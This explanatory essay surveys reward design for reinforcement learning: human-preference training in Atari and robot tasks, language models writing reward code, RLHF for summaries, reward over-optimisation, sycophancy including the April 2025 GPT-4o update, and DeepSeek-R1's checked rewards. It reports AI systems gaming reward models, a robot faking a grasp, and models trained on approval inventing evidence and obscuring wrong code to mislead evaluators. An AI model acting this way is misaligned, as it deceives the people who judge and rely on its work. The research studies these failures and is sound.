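The agent therefore receives a reward at every step, although people judge only whole clips.

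People sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the better one is obvious. If the model scores one clip 10 points above the other, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single mistaken click would change the scores a lot. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted chance of any answer above 5%. They also trained several reward models, averaged their predictions and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs made results worse on some tasks.

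| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 900 | the researchers | repeated flips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | the researchers | learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in *Enduro* | about 1,300 | the researchers | level for much of the game |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | mostly contractors | close to training on the true reward |
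| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | contractors | mixed |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of human time, during which the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments they worked on took between 30 minutes and five hours. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the cost of an Atari game at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing.

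### Human answers against the true score

For the standard tasks, the team hid the score from the agent and blacked it out on the Atari screen. They compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on the true score. They also trained agents on "synthetic" answers, which a program produced by always choosing the clip with the higher true score. Synthetic answers show how much performance an agent loses by learning from comparisons, even when every comparison is correct.

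On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward, even though the answers came from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to reward behaviour that usually precedes a high reward, which provides useful shaping. They say the scale of the rewards or the exploration settings may also have contributed.

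In the Atari games, human feedback mostly lost or drew:

- In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, even synthetic answers never matched the score.
- In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, synthetic answers matched the score or came close, and human answers were usually as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse.
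- In *Seaquest*, synthetic answers came close to the score but took longer.

Human feedback worked better than the score in *Enduro*, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes one, so the algorithm learned little from the score. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from. For a four-legged robot called Ant, people had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Their answers worked much better than synthetic ones, even though the programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

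The *Enduro* result is weaker evidence against the thesis than it looks. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the human-trained agent by learning from the score alone. The score ranks a drive that passes cars above one that doesn't, so by Ng's test the problem was the learning algorithm. Human feedback gave the agent better guidance along the way, but it didn't define the aim any better than the score did. Each result with human feedback also comes from a single training run.

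The agent that keeps level with other cars is a different case because the game's score rewards passing them. People taught it this new goal without changing the game's code. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted its behaviour.

The following year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. It then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. Comparisons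 allowed the agent to surpass the expert, and it became better than human players at *Pong* and *Enduro*.

They set their scores beside those that Hester and colleagues had published for the same kind of agent, trained with the same demonstrations but on the true score:

| Game | Average score after training on comparisons | Average score after training on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 19 | 11 |
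| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Beamrider* | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Q\*bert* | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Enduro* | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Breakout* | 85 | 310 |
| *Seaquest* | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the true score worked better than training on comparisons in seven of the nine games. The comparisons in this table were synthetic, so bad human judgement can't explain the difference. It arises partly because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 11 points beats a clip worth 10 just as a clip worth 100 does, so the reward model has trouble learning how much better one event is than another. The true score also had an advantage in this test because the agent received it at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

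### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and never updating the reward model. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to very long rallies. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play. The reward model fitted to them captured only part of the true reward, and the agent later encountered situations that were not in the clips.

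Ibarz and colleagues measured the same effect by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than the original ones, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

Karpathy's more serious objection to RLHF is based on this failure. In these games, collecting human feedback throughout training fixed it. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, raters marked it down and the next update removed it. Ibarz and colleagues saw the agent exploit the reward model briefly during such training, but found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Their result covers nine games in which a person can spot bad play within two seconds.

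Asking raters more questions doesn't help when they can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward model matched the raters' judgments, but the raters were mistaken. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

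### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

The contractors had written instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen and to judge only events they could see. In *Enduro* they still rewarded progress towards passing cars, which helped. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the same habit mostly did harm. Human answers worked better than synthetic ones only in *Beamrider* and were clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

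In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the raters punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of answers were mistakes, which were especially harmful in that game. Ibarz and colleagues describe "reward pits", where well-meant encouragement traps the agent in repetitive behaviour that makes no progress.

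*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal account of this problem. It begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether vegetables are her end or a means to it. The difference matters because healthier ice cream would please her only in the second case.

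Their mathematical example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1 and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward M. From the common state, an agent that tries to move reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state.

When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

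A person who thinks ahead will still be pleased to see the agent at the instrumental goal, because it is one step away from 100 points. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards to come, minus the average reward of 0.97 for each step. If the common state has value 0, the terminal goal has a value of 100 − 0.97 = 99.03, and the instrumental goal has a value of 99.03 − 1 − 0.97 = 97.06. The table shows what happens if this value gets mixed into the reward.

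| Reward used in training | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average per step for full rounds | Average per step for staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 95% true reward, 5% value | 3.9 | 99.95 | 1.02 | 3.9 |
| Value only | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

When value makes up only 5% of the mixture, the best policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is lowest. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

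They also show how ordinary comparisons can put value into the reward model. Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step, and people choose between them partly by how promising the final state looks. The shared starting state cancels out, so the choices depend only on the difference in value between the two final states. The standard method assumes that choices depend on the difference in *reward*, so the best-fitting reward model gives scores equal to the values plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted model mixes reward and value.

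The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so asking more questions of the same kind won't solve the problem, though it did for the frozen reward models. The problem arises even if the raters make no mistakes about what is promising. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards the change in value from one state to the next, so an agent that stays put gets nothing extra. The fitted model gives the full value again at every step.

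A task is vulnerable when the agent can't return to the real goal often and can easily remain in a promising state that earns little. *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. The game ends once the agent completes the level, but the agent can stand indefinitely on the ladder it has to cross to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent from the Ibarz experiments that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Enduro*, the agent can return to the real goal often because there is always another car to pass, which may be why rewarding progress did no harm there.

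The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of a small mixture is probably too strict for real settings. Their example outside games is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats obsessive hand-washing by asking patients to resist the urge for longer and longer periods. If its reward model gives a high score to each short success, the therapist could keep asking for one minute at a time and never finish the cure. Hand-written rewards can have the same flaw, as Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle shows, so the flaw isn't a reason to program the reward instead of asking people.

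### Reward code written by a language model

The backflip was never impossible to program. OpenAI's own post includes a hand-written reward for it, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed

The programmed reward took two hours to write, while answering questions to provide feedback took less than an hour. Hopper does flip under the programmed reward, but OpenAI describes the result as a lot less elegant. The developers compared one animation of each kind by eye, so the evidence shows that feedback was quicker and perhaps better, but not that it was necessary.

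Since then, language models have made reward code much easier to write. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each one. A *fitness function* scores the trained agents. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, its fitness and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 more. The search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran it five times per task, so each task took 400 training runs.

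The researchers tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. On 24 of the tasks (83%), its rewards did at least as well as those written by the experts who had designed the tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, after first practising with Eureka's reward for turning the pen to a given position. When the researchers removed the record of individual reward terms, the average score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where they tried this.

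Most of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the experts', and some correlated negatively with them yet worked much better. Eureka also did better when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty experiment, where trained people chose numbers that looked sensible but added up to a poor reward.

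However, Eureka relies on the fitness function, such as a check that the robot has succeeded. People had already programmed one for these tasks, but not for the backflip. The language model supplied better guidance towards an aim that people had defined.

For a humanoid learning to run, Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments on how the robot moved and what it should change. Twenty people new to the project compared videos of this runner with videos of the runner trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable. The fitness function measured running but left out some of what people like to see in a runner.

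### Succeeding in the wrong way

A programmed check can miss that a robot reached its goal in the wrong way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package to the target. The programmed check counted this as a success, and Eureka could not detect the problem because it receives only numbers.

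Their system, RDA, has GPT-5 review videos of the trained robot. In one round, the videos showed the robot leaning on the package with its body instead of using its hands, so GPT-5 rewrote the reward to give points for pushing only while both hands touched the package. The robot had reached full success early in the search, but its score for following the instruction was 0.30 at that point and rose to 0.68 over the later rounds.

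| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop tasks: follows instruction | Tabletop tasks: succeeds | Humanoid tasks: follows instruction | Humanoid tasks: succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Another language model, GPT-4.1, rather than people, scored how well the robots followed instructions. The comparison also disadvantages the experts in the humanoid tasks, because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions after the experts had written the rewards. RDA still rewarded a means as if it were the end in a basketball task, where its reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

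Eureka's rewards can also fail to produce even a technical success. *PhySA* (2026) reports a humanoid that moved its legs but ended each episode within three millimetres of its starting point. It collected 4.73 points per step, mostly from a bonus of 5 for staying upright, while a humanoid that walked collected 4.37.

Several other systems improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores a tree of possible reward functions and reports better results than earlier language-model methods. *R²E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best rewards, because Eureka builds on the latest round even when the previous one was better. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tries to remove terms that accompany success without causing it, such as a reward for scissors being open.

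A larger improvement came from having the model generate a reference motion for the robot to follow. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-6 Astra on 19 tasks for four robots, including a handstand by a robot gorilla. Fifty-seven people rated the results out of 5. When the model wrote and revised reward code in the style of Eureka, the average score was 2.10. When it first generated a reference motion and the robot earned reward for staying close to it, the average was 3.60. When it could also revise both the motion and the reward after watching the robot try, the average was 3.97. Even with a much stronger model than GPT-4, reward code alone did badly on movements that people judge by eye.

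People's choices can also directly guide a language model that writes reward code. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes six reward functions, and a person watches a video of the agent trained on each one and picks the best and the worst. The model uses these choices to write six more. Five rounds take the equivalent of 49 comparisons. In tests with simulated choices, ICPL matched or beat older methods that fit a neural reward model, with less than a thirtieth of the comparisons. It also did about as well as methods that had access to a fitness function (a programmed measure of success), which ICPL doesn't need.

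Yu and colleagues then asked real people to teach a humanoid to "jump like a real human", a task as hard to put into a formula as the backflip. These people's answers were noisier than the simulated ones, but the humanoid learned to bend both legs and jump stably. It trained on ordinary reward code throughout, and people's choices determined which code was kept.

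## Chat assistants: training on what raters prefer

Two good summaries of the same text may have few words in common, so nobody can write a function that scores a summary as reliably as a computer scores a game of Go. Researchers have long used a formula called ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. But a summary can share many words with the human-written one and still misstate what the text says.

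In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of people hired to judge summaries. When the summaries came from models trained only to imitate human writing, ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. For the better summaries produced by a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. A reward model fitted to people's choices still agreed with them 62% of the time. Summarising therefore seems to be a case where the second thesis allows human feedback, since the available formula is worse.

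### The reward and the drift penalty

The team at OpenAI started with a language model that had learned to imitate the summaries that users of the website Reddit write of their own posts. After fitting a reward model to labellers' comparisons of summaries, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to maximise

R = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The model in training writes y with probability π(y|x), the starting model writes it with probability π₀(y|x), and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 2, λ is 0.1 and training has made the summary 20 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. The average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the model's own summaries is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure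 of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, had a penalty of the same form to keep its play close to human conventions. Stiennon and colleagues used theirs to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

As in Diplomacy, the best policy under this reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, an error in the reward model might give 5 points to "The the the the", which the starting model writes once in a million answers, while all ordinary answers score 0. With λ = 1, the multiplier is 148 and the nonsense appears about once in 6,700 answers. With λ = 0.25, the multiplier is 485 million and the nonsense makes up more than 99% of answers. A large λ prevents this, but it also limits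 how much the model can improve.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

When a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) was trained on human feedback, labellers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. Human feedback had made the summaries longer, which raised their ratings. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. This model also summarised news articles well, although it had never trained on any.

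The labellers were unusually well supervised. They received detailed instructions and regular comments on their work, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The labelling took thousands of hours, and the researchers did not have the resources to put the same effort into collecting high-quality written summaries. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

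They also used an earlier version of the reward model to test what happens when the penalty is too weak. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement while people liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Maximising ROUGE had the same problem, but the summaries stopped improving sooner and at a much lower quality. Over-optimisation is therefore not a reason to prefer ROUGE to human feedback.

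### A curve for over-optimisation

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of them. They then trained a language model on a smaller model's scores, with no drift penalty in most experiments, and tracked the language model's score under the gold model as the true reward.

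For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and R is 0 at the start. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.5 as an illustration.

| Distance d | True reward R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

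Stopping at a distance of 5 gives no more improvement than stopping at 1, and by 7.4 all the improvement is gone, even though the score used in training may have risen throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the illustration, the peak moves out to a distance of 4.5 and rises to 1.79. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

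Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the reward model's scores. Random noise makes training less effective, but under simple assumptions it can't make the true reward fall. They attribute most of the fall to the second kind, errors on answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

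When they did add a drift penalty, it worked much like stopping the training early. It kept the model from drifting too far but didn't raise the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also suggests how much fresh labels could help. If developers split the same distance into k equal stages and fit a new reward model for each, the true reward is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. In the illustration, four stages give a true reward of about 5.1 at a distance of 7.4, where a single reward model gives 0. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short. The predicted benefit is consistent with the Atari experiments, where collecting comparisons throughout training prevented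 lasting exploitation.

The experiment defines the gold model as the true aim, so it includes no mistakes by human judges. It therefore tests Karpathy's objection about the network that imitates the raters, but not the objection that what raters like may be wrong.

### Whether the problem has gone away

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely. Over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

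Reward models can also still fail in crude ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a modern 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. In both tasks, the reward score kept rising while results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

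The researchers then tried adding penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent answers and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could then write a new penalty for one of them. A third model checked every answer for these habits.

| Task | Reward model only: best score | Reward model only: final score | With penalties: best score | With penalties: final score |
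|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best scores and reduced the later decline but didn't eliminate it. Language models graded the benchmarks. In counselling, one of these models had also written the penalties, but two other graders ranked the methods the same way.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They expanded the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 pairs that marked the discovered habits as worse, then trained the language model again from the start. Its benchmark score still rose and fell, and most of the exploits were new. Karpathy had predicted this. However, the researchers repaired the reward model only once and selected the new pairs automatically, so the result doesn't show that a steady supply of new human judgements would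 fail too.

### Getting more from each label

Developers also need to know how far they can safely train with the comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. The largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the square of Gao and colleagues' d. If K is the smaller of the two, more optimisation can still help. If log M is smaller, the comparisons don't contain enough information to justify going further. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

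This makes ordinary labels a slow way to improve an assistant. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Improvement is slow because finding an exceptional answer requires sampling many ordinary ones. The best of N random draws from a bell curve also improves only as the square root of log N.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger reward model instead of by people. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and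 did not train a new policy.

Their proof assumes that nobody uses information about quality to decide which answers to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. Its algorithm, from Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which of any two a person would choose. The algorithm then requests a choice between the two answers on which these predictions vary most. If the task is to label the sentiment of a comment, a choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would provide almost no information, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would show which sentiment the person thinks is correct.

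With fewer than 20,000 choices from raters, continuous updating matched a standard method that used 200,000 choices collected in advance. Earlier algorithms that updated continuously improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every answer.

They also project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion, an extrapolation far beyond their 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and also judged the final results, so even the measured tenfold reduction in choices still needs to be tested with people. If it holds, developers could afford to pay for slower, more careful judgements.

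### Choosing an answer without being able to write it

The summaries fit Karpathy's account of why RLHF helps despite its faults. The labellers only had to choose between summaries, yet the trained models wrote better ones than the Reddit users had. Another reason RLHF helps, Karpathy writes in *RLHF is just barely RL*, is that a strong enough reward model can detect when an assistant is making things up and give it a low score, so the assistant learns to avoid stating facts it is unsure of.

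Training on raters' preferences works only if raters can recognise the better answer, and a reader in a hurry may not notice an invented fact. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

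| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot website | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly rose in any of the three cases. With the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators in both tasks put in no less effort than before. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

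The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One reply supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own few tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite but failed the student's first test.

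For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward that imitated human evaluation. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the suite. Models they trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the second thesis, because a better objective was available and training on it worked better. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the effect may differ in size for today's assistants or for experts with more time.

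### Do raters reward flattery?

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy* when the agreement is undeserved. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined people's choices between pairs of answers in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected the choices. With the other features equal, people tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

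But agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user's claim is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims.

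When users made an invalid moral or personal claim, however, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so those raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters judge differently when voting for a favourite chatbot than when asked to consider values. Human feedback can therefore give different rewards depending on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

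Training can amplify even a slight bias in raters' comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes into the reward model and then becomes stronger in the policy. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then gives flattery a bonus of 0.2 points. With λ = 0.1, the best policy under the drift-penalty formula multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that originally flattered users in 10% of its answers would do so in about 45%.

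Measurements on released models show a smaller effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandoned correct answers under pressure, repeated users' opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice. It used three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate written example answers. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 71.4% of the time before this imitation stage and 91.8% after it, and training on preferences left the figure unchanged.

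The largest later increase in the study came when the model OLMo 3 trained on automatically checked tasks. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, so replacing raters with automatic checks doesn't guarantee less sycophancy. Yang and colleagues give good reason to look for sycophancy in the written examples. But their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, so the results don't rule out a large effect from reinforcement learning that rewards users' approval.

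### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added that kind of approval to the reward for GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the updated version on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

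OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of a user and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report an experiment that separated the changes' effects. Later evidence makes it plausible that memory contributed. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points.

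Giving a thumbs-up requires less of people than making the comparisons in the summary experiment. Users see one answer and report whether they liked it, often without knowing whether it was correct or what a more candid answer would have been.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

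The company first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some future versions early. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials looked good.

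## Mathematics and programming: rewards from automatic checks

Rewriting Java code in Python now looks like a poor example of a task with no objective reward, because a computer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Karpathy's August 2024 post on RLHF listed it among tasks that seemed to have no such reward, according to the extracts on Simon Willison's blog. A month after the post, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its training method, which other developers soon copied.

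These developers kept the learning algorithms of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models. Karpathy's remark that nobody had convincingly shown true reinforcement learning on a language model is therefore out of date for mathematics and code, but not for jokes and article summaries, which still have no such check.

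### Scoring answers against their own group

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. Training started from a model that had learned to predict text, and the model was given no worked solutions to imitate. The reward was the sum of two automatic checks, weighted equally. The accuracy check compared the final answer to a mathematics question with the known answer, or ran the code for a programming problem against a set of tests. The format check looked for markers separating the reasoning from the answer, and neither check evaluated the reasoning itself.

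For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. The algorithm scored each answer by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77, and it writes four answers. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Answer | Likely mistake | Accuracy | Format | Reward r | Score A |
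|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| 75 | left out 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 78 | counted 1 as a prime | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 58 | left out 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. All four answers passed the format check, so it has no effect on their scores. If three answers had been right, each would have scored +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the algorithm responds most strongly to the rarer result.

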